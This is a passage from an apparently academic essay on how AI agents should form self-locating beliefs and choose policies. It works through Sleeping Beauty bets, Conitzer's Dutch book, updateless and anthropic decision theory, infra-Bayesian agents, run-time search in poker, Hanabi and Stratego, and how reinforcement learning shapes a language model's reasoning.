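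The advantage appears when the bet becomes more complicated. Suppose the program receives a report that the coin fell Heads, from a source that is right 90% of the time. Standard methods give Heads a probability of 0.9. Multiplying 0.9 by one awakening and 0.1 by five, then rescaling, gives the thirder a credence in Heads of about 0.64. At b = 3 the agent rightly accepts, since the bet is now worth 0.9 × 3 − 0.1 × 5, or 2.2 per run. An agent following the policy that compares b with N declines the bet and forgoes this expected gain.

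The builders could include such reports in training, but ten yes-or-no clues have 1,024 combinations, each of which can occur with any N and b. A network may learn to combine the clues correctly, although a good score on the combinations it practised does not prove that it has. An agent with separate beliefs can process the clues with ordinary probability theory and apply the counts afterwards. If the stakes change, only the last step of its reasoning changes, and it can use the same credence for other decisions, such as whether to pay for a second report.

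For self-locating agents, the builders can't choose the two parts independently, since only two of the four pairings work. They may not realize which kind of credences they have. Briggs considers the Brier score, which penalizes a credence by the square of its distance from the truth (1 if the coin fell Heads, 0 if it fell Tails). With N = 5, the expected penalty is lowest for a credence in Heads of 1/6 if one adds up the penalties from all awakenings, or 1/2 if one averages them within each run.

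Engineers who train a belief module on a log with one record per awakening get a thirder if they weight every record equally and a halfer if they weight every run equally. If a second team then connects the thirder module to a planner that treats the current choice as a choice for all awakenings, the system has the threshold of 25, even though each component may have passed its own tests.

Another limit is that a thirder's credences depend on the policy when actions can change the number of awakenings, as immobilizing the car for good does. The belief module then requires the policy as an input, but the decision module needs the beliefs to choose that policy. Conitzer's first condition for additive games excludes this circularity.

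### The price of a wrong model

The agent also needs an accurate model. In self-locating situations, a small mistake in the model can lead to large losses, because the agent multiplies probabilities by numbers of positions. Suppose N is always 2, but the program allows for the possibility that someone is replaying it, and so assigns a probability of 10% to N being 300 and 90% to N being 2. The expected number of awakenings on Tails is then 31.8, so both sound pairings decline any bet with b below 31.8. At b = 10, they give up 4 per run, which the trained program collects because its threshold is 2.

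If the agent gave its suspicion a probability of 1%, the threshold would be 4.98, and it would accept at b = 10. Its choice therefore depends on whether it gives 1% or 10% to a possibility about which it may have no data. But if N is 300, the trained program loses an average of 145 per run at b = 10. Ignoring the possibility of replays is also a bet on N, and a program that does so never calculates its possible loss.

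An explicit model is easier to repair. If the 10% is too high, an engineer can find the number, check its source and change it, which improves every decision that depends on it. The trained program's threshold of 2 is not labelled as an assumption about N, so nobody reading its weights would know to revise it when N changes. But a wrong number in a shared model damages every decision that uses it, whereas an error in a policy may affect only the inputs that trigger it.

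The case for run-time beliefs is therefore strongest when the agent can learn N from its situation, for instance from the terms of the bet. Both sound pairings then adjust without further training, whether N is 5 or 300. If the agent has to guess N, it may do worse than a policy that makes no estimate of N.

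## Could the agent work out the whole policy at run time instead?

An agent with an accurate model can still adopt a poor policy if it judges one choice at a time. Suppose two copies of a program receive identical inputs, and each must choose A or B. They earn 2 if both choose B, 1 if both choose A, and 0 otherwise. They know the rules but can't communicate.

If each copy chooses B with probability b, the ex ante value is 2b² + (1 − b)². It is 1 when b = 0, falls to 2/3 at b = 1/3, and rises to 2 at b = 1. But a thirder who follows CDT and expects the other copy to choose A gets 1 from A and 0 from B, so both copies choosing A is stable. Gradient training follows the slope, 6b − 2, so it also ends at A if b starts below 1/3. Better credences wouldn't help, since halfers and thirders agree that the agent is equally likely to be either copy.

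EDT finds B. The agent takes its own choice as showing what the other copy does, so it compares 2 with 1.

Now suppose one copy sees a red screen and the other a green one. The policy must then specify a choice for each colour, and an EDT agent may treat its choice as evidence only about copies that see the same colour. If it plans to choose A on both screens, switching to B on red alone lowers its earnings from 1 to 0, and so does switching on green alone. It therefore stays with A, and the copies earn half of what they could, even though the colours have nothing to do with the payoffs.

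The agent could instead reason that the same program will make the same choice on both screens. It would then choose B, but in other situations this reasoning leads to a sure loss.

### What a choice in the white room shows about the black room

Conitzer's Dutch book, published in *Synthese* in 2015, uses a variant of Sleeping Beauty in which Beauty wakes on both Monday and Tuesday, and forgets Monday's waking. One coin toss determines whether Monday's room is white or black. A second determines whether Tuesday's room is grey or the opposite of Monday's colour, so there are four equally probable runs.

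Before the experiment, a bookmaker offers Beauty a bet that wins 22 if Tuesday's room is grey and loses 20 if it isn't. Whenever she wakes in a white or black room, he offers another bet, which loses 24 if Tuesday's room is grey and wins 9 if it isn't. The table shows what she wins or loses if she accepts every bet.

| Monday's room, Tuesday's room | White, grey | White, black | Black, white | Black, grey |
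|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet before the experiment | 22 | −20 | −20 | 22 |
| Bet in the white room | −24 | 9 | 9 | no bet |
| Bet in the black room | no bet | 9 | 9 | −24 |
| Total | −2 | −2 | −2 | −2 |

Suppose Beauty wakes in the white room. Three of the runs include a white room exactly once, so halfers and thirders both give each of these runs a probability of 1/3. Under CDT she values the bet at 2/3 × 9 − 1/3 × 24 = −2 and declines. Under EDT she reasons that if she accepts here, she also accepts in the black room, so she gains 18 in each of the two runs without a grey room, and she values accepting at 2/3 × 18 − 1/3 × 24 = 4. She would reason the same way in the black room, and the bet before the experiment also has a positive expected value, so she accepts every bet and loses 2 whatever happens.

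Accepting in both rooms has an ex ante value of −3. Beauty calculates +4 because she counts the black room's wins but leaves out its only loss, which occurs in the run with a black room and then a grey one. She has ruled out that run because she has seen white.

Briggs's proof that halfers who follow EDT avoid sure losses doesn't apply here, because it assumes that every awakening looks the same. Changing the credence rule doesn't help either, because halfers and thirders have the same credences in Conitzer's scheme. *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* (2026) defends halving against Hitchcock's Dutch book by arguing that CDT is the wrong decision theory for Sleeping Beauty, but Conitzer's scheme works against EDT.

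Beauty could avoid accepting the bets by holding her beliefs about the black room fixed while she decides in the white one. Conitzer considers this unreasonable if she knows that the colour has no influence on how she decides. Even if she were only 99% confident of making the same choice in both rooms, she would still accept the bets. Builders may be able to check whether the colour enters a program's decision more easily than a neurologist could check this in a person.

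The scheme also works without amnesia. Conitzer describes two agents who reason alike and share an account. One wakes only in white rooms and the other only in black ones. They can't communicate, and together they lose 2 in every run. Two sessions of one AI system that trade for the same owner could be in this position.

An EDT agent therefore does well with the coloured screens if it lets its other choice vary, and with the coloured rooms if it holds that choice fixed. An agent that compares whole policies by their ex ante value gets both right. It lets every choice vary, but it also sums over every run, including those its current observation rules out.

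### Predictors that are not exact copies

Sometimes the choices that depend on the agent's policy are made by someone who only resembles the agent. Cooper and colleagues try to handle such cases within CDT by extending thirding. In one such case, Dorothea plays a prisoner's dilemma against her forgetful twin, who decides twice and counts as defecting after even one defection. Dorothea gets 3 if both cooperate, 5 if only she defects, 2 if both defect and 0 if only the twin defects.

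If Dorothea cooperates with probability p, she expects her twin to cooperate at each decision with probability F = 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³. Her ex ante value is 2(1 − p) + 3F², which peaks at about 2.19 when p is near 0.88. Always defecting gives 2.08.

Dorothea can reproduce F by imagining that her twin polls three simulations of her at each decision. This gives her a credence of 6/7 in being simulated. A simulated Dorothea affects the majority only if the other two simulations disagree, which happens with probability 2p(1 − p). Her choice then determines whether the twin's probability of cooperating is 1/6 or 5/6. At p = 0.88, cooperating gains about 1/3 on average if she is simulated and loses 2 if she is real. Since 6/7 × 1/3 equals 1/7 × 2, she is indifferent and can stay with the best policy.

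She could also stay with always defecting. If the other two simulations defect, her vote can't change the majority, so she would only lose by cooperating. The extended method allows the best policy but doesn't require it, just as thirding with CDT allowed the two copies to choose either B or A.

The general version multiplies the reach weight of each position by a number for how strongly behaviour there responds to the agent's policy, without needing imaginary simulations. It also translates each of the agent's actions into the corresponding change in behaviour at that position. These numbers are not unique. For example, Dorothea could imagine that her twin runs a fourth simulation each time and ignores it. Her credence in being real would drop from 1/7 to 1/9, but CDT would allow exactly the same policies. It is hard to see what evidence she could use to decide which credence is correct.

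The method relies on slopes, so it can fail when the dependence jumps suddenly. Suppose that in a version of Newcomb's problem, the transparent box holds 1 and the predictor reads the agent's code. The predictor puts 10 in the opaque box if the agent's probability of taking only that box is at least 1/2, and otherwise leaves it empty. The best policy is to take only the opaque box with probability exactly 1/2, which earns 10.5 on average.

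To stay with that policy, a CDT agent must value its two actions equally. Suppose it thinks it may be in the predictor's position, where its action would decide whether the opaque box is full. Taking one box gains 10 there and loses 1 in the real situation, so the agent needs a credence of 1/11 in being in the predictor's position. If the prize is 20, the best probability is still 1/2, but the credence must be 1/21. Cooper and colleagues require that beliefs about location not depend on payoffs, so no rule that meets their requirement can give both credences.

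They also prove the stronger result that, in one decision problem, the best policy is incompatible with CDT under any acceptable rule. Roughly, an acceptable rule gives some credence to being any exact copy that may exist, and none to positions that cannot occur. An agent that compares the values of whole policies has no such difficulty with jumps. It can calculate that a probability of 1/2 earns 10.5 without deciding whether it might be the predictor.

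### Choosing the policy before looking at the input

Wei Dai proposed such a procedure, later known as updateless decision theory, in the 2009 blog post *Towards a New Decision Theory*. The agent has access to its own program, S, and an input, X, which contains all its memories and sensory data. It also has a list of programs that describe ways the world might be, with a weight for each program and a utility for what happens when that program runs. For each possible output, the agent works out how these programs would run if S gave that output on X. It then chooses the output with the highest weighted utility.

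The agent needs no credence about its location, because its choice applies wherever S receives X. With identical screens, the program for the world runs S twice on the same input, so the agent compares 2 for B with 1 for A. The calculation also covers programs with different code that are logically certain to give the same output as S.

The agent doesn't rule out possible worlds when it receives its input, either. Programs that never run S on X stay in the sum with their original weights. Most of them contribute the same amount whatever the agent chooses, so it can ignore them, but there are exceptions, as in counterfactual mugging, where a predictor tosses a fair coin. On Heads, it asks the agent for $100. On Tails, it pays the agent $10,000 if it predicts that the agent would have paid on Heads.

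An agent that sees Heads and updates on it compares losing $100 with losing nothing, and refuses to pay. An updateless agent still counts the Tails branch, because the prediction there depends on what the agent does on Heads. If the predictor is reliable, paying has an ex ante value of 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100, or $4,950. The LessWrong wiki page *Updateless Decision Theory* points out that agents that follow CDT or EDT would agree to pay if asked before the toss, but refuse once they face the request. Such agents have a reason to modify themselves, which is risky.

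An updateless agent can still learn, because its policy can give different outputs for different inputs. In one of Dai's examples, someone draws balls without replacement from an urn of five red and five white balls, and the agent predicts the colour of each. After one red ball, the best policy assigns a probability of 4/9 to the next ball being red, just as ordinary conditioning does.

Dai's first version chooses an output for one input at a time, so it can leave the copies with red and green screens at A. His later version chooses the whole mapping from inputs to outputs. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, states the calculation for a mapping f as follows:

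*expected utility of f = sum, over the possible histories E, of (probability of E if the agent implements f) × (utility of E)*

The agent finds the best mapping before it looks at its input, then looks up the entry for the input it received. There are four mappings for the two screens. Choosing A on both earns 1, choosing B on both earns 2, and the two mixed mappings earn 0, so the agent chooses B. In Conitzer's case, accepting the bet costs an average of 1.5 in the white room and 1.5 in the black room, so the agent declines in both.

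This procedure gives the agent the same problem the builders had. Two outputs and 20 inputs already allow more than a million deterministic mappings. Finding the best policy is NP-hard in general, but the agent can save work by considering only inputs whose outputs affect one another, and in an additive game it can treat each information set separately.

Copies that work out the policy separately must also arrive at the same one. Suppose one copy sees a red screen and another a green screen, and they earn something only if their choices differ. The policies "A on red, B on green" and "B on red, A on green" are then equally good. If each copy breaks the tie at random, the red copy may adopt the first policy and the green copy the second, so both choose A and earn nothing. The builders can prevent this by giving every copy the same fixed rule for ties. A trained policy avoids the problem because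 every copy has the same weights.

### Values in place of credences

Armstrong (2011), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, also avoids credences about location. His agent uses its own utility function, the probabilities an outsider would assign to each possible world, and the fact that its copies decide alike.

Suppose that at every awakening, someone offers Sleeping Beauty a coupon that costs x pounds and pays £1 if the coin fell Tails. If all her profits go to one cause, buying has an ex ante value of ½ × 2(1 − x) − ½x, or 1 − 3x/2. She should buy at any price below 67 pence, as a thirder would under CDT. If she instead cares about the average profit per awakening within a run, the probability of Tails is still 1/2, but the value is ½(1 − x) − ½x, or ½ − x, and her limit is 50 pence, as for a halfer under CDT.

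The limit also depends on whose welfare Beauty averages. If she includes ten other people who have no part in the bet, her limit rises to about 65 pence, and it approaches 67 pence as she includes more of them. Armstrong compares this to a familiar problem for some halfers, whose credences change with the set of observers they count.

The builders therefore don't have to choose between 1/2 and 1/3 as the coin's probability, but they must specify how to combine the results from several copies. If all the copies trade from one account, adding the results is the natural choice. For agents that care only about themselves, the price depends on which copies they regard as themselves.

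Armstrong introduces self-confirming linkings to deal with agents that are not identical. A linking limits which combinations of choices two agents can make. It is self-confirming if it comes true whenever both agents believe it. For the copies with coloured screens, "we will choose alike" is self-confirming, because each copy will choose B if it believes this. An agent that follows Armstrong's theory accepts such a linking with any agent that would do the same.

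The copies' decisions may be linked only in some situations. In Armstrong's example, a separate coin toss for each copy of Beauty determines whether she likes the coupon's colour, which would make it worth 5 pence more to her. The copies can rely on deciding alike at prices below 67 pence or above about 72 pence, but not in between. Armstrong leaves open how agents with different goals should divide what they gain by cooperating.

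### Whose prior, and from what standpoint?

Both theories need probabilities that don't depend on the agent's current input. If the builders foresaw the situation, they can supply these probabilities. But if an insurer replays accidents on a server, and the builders never considered this, none of the programs on the agent's list runs S on the server's input. Every output for that input then has the same expected utility. Training left the response to the "restored from a backup" message undetermined for the same reason. If the server's input looks just like the road's, the agent gets an answer, but the calculation ignores the replays.

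An agent that can extend its own model might add the insurer to its list when it finds evidence of replays. It then has to decide how much weight the new program should have had from the start. It can't use everything it now knows, because that would be updating. Suppose nobody foresaw counterfactual mugging, and the agent first hears of it when the predictor asks for $100. The agent learns both that this predictor exists and that the coin landed Heads. To value paying at $4,950, it must use the first fact and ignore the second. The formula doesn't specify which parts of its present knowledge belong to the earlier standpoint.

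The weights the agent gives to predictors it hasn't met can also matter. Suppose a contrary predictor might also ask for $100 on Heads, but on Tails pay $10,000 only to agents that would have refused. If the agent can't tell the two predictors apart and gives the original one a probability of w, paying is worth $10,000w − $5,050 more than refusing. The agent should therefore pay only if w is above 50.5%, but it may have no data for estimating w in a situation nobody foresaw.

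Dai's post suggests avoiding an incomplete list by including every mathematical structure by default. The list then covers every situation that mathematics can describe, and the weights express how much the agent cares about each possible world. This answers the objection in principle, but someone still has to choose the weights, and no computer could examine every structure. Dai also leaves open how an agent should reason about calculations it can't complete, for which his design has only a placeholder, a "mathematical intuition subroutine", and how to translate people's preferences about the physical world into preferences about programs.

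A commenter under the post takes the creator's standpoint instead, imagining that the creator had enough time and computing power to write a lookup table with the best output for every possible input. The agent should return the entry for the input it has received. Another commenter called this "'pass the buck' decision theory". The proposal settles whose prior to use, and a creator with unlimited time would presumably have thought of the insurer. But the real creator never formed a view about replays, so the agent has to guess what an idealized version of the creator would have believed.

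Armstrong argues that even agents that never had an earlier self, such as copies created only after the coin toss, should decide as if a common ancestor had chosen a policy for them. His reason is that how a problem came about shouldn't matter if the agents, choices, outcomes and probabilities are the same. As support, he imagines that Beauty has forgotten everything before Monday and that someone offers to sell her those memories back while she decides. It seems she shouldn't pay, since nothing in them would improve her decision. If he is right, the agent doesn't need a real earlier self, but the imaginary ancestor would still have to assign a probability to replays.

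*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* treats updateless choices as a way of cooperating with one's past self, which makes it easier to accept that an agent should pay $100 after seeing Heads. But if the past self never thought of the predictor, it made no plan for the agent to follow, so the agent must again work out what its past self would have planned.

These replies address the missing standpoint better than the missing probabilities. For instance, an updateless agent facing the N-awakenings bet accepts if b is above the expected value of N, as do the thirder with CDT and the halfer with EDT. Its decision is therefore no less sensitive to the guess about replays than theirs, even though it doesn't use location credences.

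### Acting on the worst case

An agent can also avoid committing to a single prior. An infra-Bayesian agent keeps a set of possible models without assigning probabilities to them. It evaluates each policy by its expected reward under the worst model in the set and chooses the policy with the highest value. Where the agent has reliable probabilities, it can average over models in the usual way. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built a small agent of this kind in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*.

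Unlike an ordinary Bayesian, the agent also keeps the value it expected in a branch after an observation rules that branch out, and treats it as a fixed amount in later calculations. This is meant to keep its later choices consistent with its earlier plan, which is also the purpose of updateless decision theory.

Aryal and colleagues first checked that, with a single model, their agent behaved exactly like a Bayesian one in four simple two-armed bandit problems. They then tested it on a version of Newcomb's problem in which the opaque box holds 10 or nothing and the transparent box holds 1. Taking one box is better if the predictor's accuracy is above 55%, and the agent chose correctly both above and below that threshold. They report that it also found the best policy in a coordination game and in the Damascus problem, including an asymmetric version.

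The value-based learners that Bell and colleagues studied can fail in Newcomb's problem, so this is an improvement. But the agent had nothing to learn, because it already knew all the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy. It succeeded because it compared whole policies. The worst-case rule played no part, since an agent that compared whole policies using ordinary probabilities would also take one box.

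That rule does matter in their experiment with traps. One arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7, and the other with probability 0.3. In a risky world, the better arm also has some chance of a loss of 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent does not assign a probability to the world being risky, whereas the Bayesian agents start with a prior of 99% or 1%. The table shows results for agents that always choose the arm they currently consider best. Regret is the total expected shortfall compared with an agent that knows which world it is in.

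| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Median regret | Catastrophe rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian with a prior of 99% | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian with a prior of 1% | 609.6 | 65% |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 0% |
| 1% | Bayesian with a prior of 1% | 0.4 | 1.5% |

When most worlds are risky, the infra-Bayesian agent does as well as a Bayesian agent with the correct prior, and far better than one with a badly wrong prior. When most worlds are safe, its caution makes it lose about 39 more than the Bayesian agent. Protection against a catastrophe may justify that extra loss, but this depends on how common risky worlds are, which the agent was designed to work without knowing.

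In another test, the probabilities of reward could change at every step, between 0.3 and 0.7 for one arm and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the other. The agent always chose the second arm, which guarantees at least 0.4 on average. Aryal and colleagues compared this agent with Bayesian agents that were certain of one extreme combination of probabilities, but they acknowledge that a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior would also have chosen the second arm.

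All these problems are small and stateless, meaning one round doesn't change the situation in the next. None involves an agent that loses its memory or can't tell how many copies of it exist. The worst-case rule also can protect an agent against only the possibilities in its set. In the N-awakenings bet, an agent that considers N = 2 and N = 300 possible, without assigning them probabilities, declines whenever b is below 300, even if N is really 2. If nobody thought to include 300, the agent accepts at b = 10 and is as exposed to replays as the trained program was.

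## What do game-playing programs that add run-time search to a trained policy show?

Working out a whole policy at run time takes too much computation for most real problems. Programs that play card and board games instead compute a policy for the whole game in advance and improve only the part they need during play. They are the best-measured combination of training and run-time reasoning, but their uncertainty is mostly about which cards or pieces the other players have, not where the program is in the game.

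### An unexpected bet in poker

No-limit two-player Texas hold'em, in which players can bet almost any amount, has about 10¹⁶¹ decision points, compared with about 10¹³ when bet sizes are fixed. In *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games*, Brown and Sandholm (2017) therefore approximately solve a smaller version of the game, with only a few bet sizes, before play begins. They call the resulting policy a blueprint.

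Suppose the blueprint has a response to a bet of $100, but the opponent bets $101. Earlier programs treated such a bet as if it were a similar one in the blueprint. Brown and Sandholm's program works out a new response instead. It builds the part of the game that follows the $101 bet, including every hand either player could hold, and solves it during play, using values from the blueprint to fit the new strategy to the rest of the game. It then adds the bet and the new strategy to the blueprint, and repeats the process if the opponent makes another unlisted bet.

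One experiment tested this in a simplified form of hold'em where players could bet half the pot, three quarters of it or all of it. One player's blueprint lacked the three-quarter bet. The experiment measured exploitability, which is how much more a player loses to an opponent who has adapted perfectly to its strategy than it would lose with ideal play. When the player treated the missing bet as one its blueprint included, exploitability was 1,465 thousandths of a big blind (a forced bet) per hand. Re-solving reduced this to between 119 and 150, depending on the method.

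Libratus, a program that used these techniques, beat four top specialists over 120,000 hands in January 2017, winning an average of 0.147 big blinds per hand. From the third betting round on, it re-solved the game after every bet its opponent made.

### Beliefs taken from the blueprint

To start solving from the middle of a game, the program needs a probability for each position in its information set. The rules of poker give the probability of each deal, but the opponent's bets also reveal something about her cards. How much they reveal depends on how she plays each hand, which the program can estimate from the blueprint.

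Brown and Sandholm illustrate this with a coin game. Player 1 sees how a fair coin landed and can either sell it or play. Selling earns her $0.50 on Heads and costs her $0.50 on Tails. If she plays, Player 2 guesses how the coin landed, and she loses $1 if he is right and wins $1 if he is wrong. Suppose the blueprint has her play three quarters of the time on Heads and half the time on Tails. When she plays, the probability of Heads is then 0.75/(0.75 + 0.5), or 3/5. A program that plays as Player 2 and relies on this probability will always guess Heads.

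Player 1 can exploit that by selling every Heads coin and playing every Tails coin, which earns her an average of $0.75. Against Player 2's original blueprint, a rather poor mixture of guesses, she could average only $0.50, so the search made him easier to beat. If he guessed Heads a quarter of the time and Tails otherwise, she could average at most $0.

The belief of 3/5 was right only if Player 1 followed the blueprint. "Safe" re-solving removes that assumption by adding an imaginary choice for her at the start of the part of the game being solved. For each way the coin could have fallen, she can enter that part or take what her best play would have earned against the blueprint. If Player 2 always guessed Heads, she would enter with Tails and gain from it, so the solver has to look for a strategy that prevents this. The resulting strategy is never more exploitable than the blueprint. The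 solver still weights the positions by chance and by Player 2's own past strategy, which it takes from the blueprint.

An unlisted bet also leaves the program's beliefs undefined. The blueprint gives the bet probability zero with every hand, so calculating the belief after the bet means dividing zero by zero, as it did for the program that woke up and saw "replay 212". One solution is to go back to the point just before the bet, where the beliefs are still defined, add the bet and re-solve everything from there. If the bet was the first action of the game, this means re-solving the whole game. Starting after the bet with the safe method takes less computation. This method needs no probability for the opponent's choice, but it does need an estimate of what she could have earned otherwise, which the blueprint provides.

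Trusting the blueprint's beliefs often works well, but not always. In a larger test game, it reduced the exploitability of a crude blueprint from 284 to 66 thousandths of a big blind per hand. With a much more detailed blueprint, it raised exploitability from 41 to 397, while Brown and Sandholm's best method lowered it to 9.

### Searching with a partner in Hanabi

In Hanabi, players cooperate to build five stacks of cards, for a maximum score of 25. Each player sees everyone's cards except her own, and the players can exchange only limited hints. In *Improving Policies via Search in Cooperative Partially Observable Games*, Lerer, Hu and colleagues (2019) added search to several existing policies, which the players had agreed on in advance.

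When only one player searches, she keeps a list of the hands she might be holding, with a probability for each. Whenever her partner acts, she removes the hands for which her partner would have acted differently under the agreed policy. On her own turn, she draws hands from the list and, for each possible action, simulates the rest of the game with both players following the agreed policy. She then takes the action with the highest average score.

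The table shows average scores in two-player games, with the share of perfect games in brackets. SmartBot follows rules written by a person, and reinforcement learning produced the other two policies.

| Agreed policy | No search | One player searches | Both players search |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmartBot | 22.99 (29.6%) | 24.21 (59.1%) | 24.46 (64.8%) |
| DQN | 23.45 (46.8%) | 24.30 (63.5%) | 24.49 (67.7%) |
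| SAD | 24.08 (56.1%) | 24.53 (71.1%) | 24.61 (75.5%) |

Most of the gain comes from the first searcher. Her list of the hands she might hold is accurate because her partner keeps to the agreed policy. If he also searches, he will sometimes choose an action that the policy wouldn't, and she may then remove her real hand from the list, or even every hand. Lerer and colleagues avoided the empty list by adding some uncertainty about the partner's policy. But when both SmartBot players searched independently and acted on any apparent gain, they scored only about 14, compared with 22.99 without search. When they deviated from the policy only for an apparent gain of at least 0.2 points, they scored 24.18, which was still no better than with one searcher.

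The results in the last column of the table required more preparation. The players agree on the search procedure as well as the policy, down to the random seed, so that each can reproduce the other's search. Neither knows everything the other can see, so they have to work out what the searching player would do in every situation she might be in, given what both players know. In a two-player game there can be nearly 10 million such situations. The searcher must include even those she knows are not real, because her partner's later beliefs depend on what she would have done in them. An updateless agent likewise needs a policy for inputs it hasn't received, but the Hanabi players choose each action separately instead of optimizing them all together.

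To limit computation, the players agree to reproduce a search only once the number of possible situations falls below a set limit, and they can wait for later hints to reduce that number. With a limit of 10,000, SmartBot players searched on 86% of turns instead of 50%, and raised their score from 24.21 to 24.48. This took about 1,000 times as many simulated games.

Lerer and colleagues prove that neither form of search can lower the expected score, apart from a sampling error that shrinks as the number of simulations grows. The proof requires accurate beliefs, which depend on knowing the other players' policies exactly. Lerer and colleagues consider this requirement reasonable in cases such as self-driving cars made by one company. Two copies of one program that must both choose B could also meet it by sharing a procedure.

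### Learned beliefs and larger games

A program can list the 1,326 different hands a poker player can hold, but in Stratego, a board game in which each player arranges 40 pieces in secret, there are more than 10³³ possible arrangements. *Learned Belief Search* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) replaces the exact list of possibilities with an approximate model that a network learns. CHAI's *NeurIPS Paper* (2021), a notice from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, describes another change, fine-tuning the program's policy network during play.

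*Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) describes Ataraxos, the first program to play Stratego better than the best humans. It beat Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, with 15 wins, 4 draws and 1 loss. Ataraxos first learns a policy by playing against itself. A second network learns from games played with the final policy to predict the opponent's hidden pieces. Before each move, the program samples possible arrangements of those pieces from this network and simulates the candidate moves. It then updates its policy once, much as in training, but only for the current decision. A penalty keeps the updated policy close to the trained one.

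| Version | Elo rating (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Trained policy without search | 2095 (2091–2100) |
| Search used against Niemeijer | 2218 (2177–2266) |
| Search with beliefs that treat past moves as random | 2148 (2108–2188) |
| Search without the penalty for leaving the trained policy | 1733 (1701–1761) |

Search adds 123 points, which on the usual Elo formula means scoring about 67% against the version without search. It also takes about 300 times as much computing time per move. Replacing the learned beliefs with cruder ones loses more than half of the gain, although the two intervals overlap slightly. Removing the penalty leaves the program well below its level without search. Sokota and colleagues explain that the simulations use the trained policy for both players, so without the penalty the search overfits to quirks of that policy that real opponents don't share.

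The same techniques raised the two-player Hanabi score to 24.65, with 77.5% perfect games, when both players searched. This is only slightly above the 2019 result, but the search as described doesn't require players to reproduce one another's calculations. In games with two to five players, the score rose with each additional player who searched, probably because a single restrained update keeps each player close to the policy the others assume when forming their beliefs.

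One update per decision also limits how much the search can gain. Kubicek, Lisý and Sandholm (2026), in *Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games*, continue reinforcement learning for many steps during play. In the large test games, all their methods improved on the trained policy by more than the one-step search of Ataraxos did. In Battleship, the methods won more than 80% of games against an opponent that didn't search, even though the opponent's policy got the same extra computing time for ordinary training. In small games, where one can calculate exploitability exactly, the methods greatly improved weak policies but made the strongest ones slightly worse in two of the three games.

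More steps also make the beliefs outdated. As the strategy changes during play, the program has to retrain its belief model too, or it will optimize against positions its old strategy would have produced. Kubicek and colleagues also restore the original weights after every game, because changes meant for one situation affected the program's behaviour in others.

Even with correct beliefs, a search may not recover a good mixture of actions. In an example from the same paper, two players secretly choose Heads or Tails. Player 1 gets 1 if both choose Heads, 2 if both choose Tails and nothing otherwise, and Player 2 tries to minimize Player 1's payoff. In equilibrium, each chooses Heads with probability 2/3. If Player 1 believes this about Player 2, both of her actions are worth 2/3, so a search at that point could have her choose Heads every time. Player 2 could then switch to Tails and leave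 her with nothing. The absent-minded driver was likewise indifferent between his actions at c = 2/3.

### Differences from self-locating situations

In all these games, the program has the rules. Brown and Sandholm deliberately left the three-quarter bet out of one blueprint, but when the opponent made that bet, the program could still use the rules to determine its cost and which moves could follow. The bet was like a combination of road conditions that the car's simulator could have produced but never did. The insurer's replays are a different kind of surprise because the AI has no rules for them.

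Safe re-solving wouldn't fill that gap. It doesn't need a probability for the unlisted bet because one poker player's gain is the other's loss, so the program only has to guard against whatever helps its opponent most. An insurer who replays accidents isn't trying to make the AI lose, so planning for the worst case could again make the AI too cautious.

The players also usually remember their own moves. Brown and Sandholm assume perfect recall, under which a game can pass through each information set only once. With no repeat visits to count, thirding and halving give the same credences, so the success of these programs is not evidence for either rule.

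When an agent does forget, a search that assumes the trained policy everywhere else can make things worse. Suppose training left the absent-minded driver with c = 0.5, which is worth 1.25 per trip, and he searches at each junction as the single Hanabi player does. If he is a thirder, he gives the first junction a credence of 2/3. Continuing is then worth 2/3 × 2.5 + 1/3 × 1 = 2, and exiting is worth 1/3 × 4 ≈ 1.33, so he continues. He makes the same calculation at the other junction and ends up at the motel, with a payoff of 1 instead of 1.25. Like two Hanabi players who search independently, he wrongly assumes at each junction that the trained policy decides what happens at the other.

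A restrained update like the one in Ataraxos would help him. If each search raised his probability of continuing only from 0.5 to 0.6, as a single training step did, he would average 1.32.

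## If training shapes the reasoning itself, which rules will a language model follow in a new case?

Programmers wrote the search procedures that the poker, Hanabi and Stratego programs run during play, but nobody writes such a procedure for a language model. Reinforcement learning rewards the model when the text it produces before acting leads to a good result, so training shapes how the model reasons at run time as well as what it does.

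### Scoring the answer selects the reasoning

Suppose engineers train a language model on the N-awakenings bet. The model reads the terms, writes out some reasoning and ends with "accept" or "decline". The engineers score only the result. The probability that the model accepts is

*sum, over the possible reasoning texts, of (probability of writing the text) × (probability of accepting after it)*

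A policy-gradient method raises the probability of every word in a sample that scored well, including the words of the reasoning. If one line of argument leads to good bets more often than another, the model comes to use it more. The arguments that training favours may therefore contain a rule for credences and a rule for decisions, even though the engineers never chose either.

Before training, a model might reason like a thirder who follows CDT in 60% of its samples, like a halfer who follows EDT in 30%, and like a halfer who follows CDT in 10%. The halfer with CDT accepts bets it should decline, so training makes that reasoning rare. The other two pairings give the same answer for every N and b, so they earn the same scores. But the simplest policy-gradient method strengthens each style of reasoning in proportion to its probability times its advantage over the average score. Thirding with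 CDT starts out twice as common as halving with EDT, so it is strengthened twice as much and its lead grows. Which of the two rules the model ends up with therefore depends largely on what it tended to write before this training.

The difference matters in problems that training left out. The table shows what an agent with each pairing chooses in two of the bets, in the white room of Conitzer's Dutch book, and in the game where two copies earn 2 if both choose B and 1 if both choose A. The white-room column assumes that an EDT agent expects to make the same choice in both rooms.

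| Reasoning | Bet, N = 5, b = 3 | Bet, N = 5, b = 10 | White room | Two copies, expecting A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thirding with CDT | decline | accept | decline | A |
| Halving with EDT | decline | accept | accept | B |
| Halving with CDT | accept | accept | decline | A |
| Thirding with EDT | decline | decline | accept | B |
| Best whole policy | decline | accept | decline | B |

The two bets rule out both halving with CDT and thirding with EDT. A model that passes both bets could still lose money in the coloured rooms or earn only half of what two copies could, and neither failure could be predicted from its training score.

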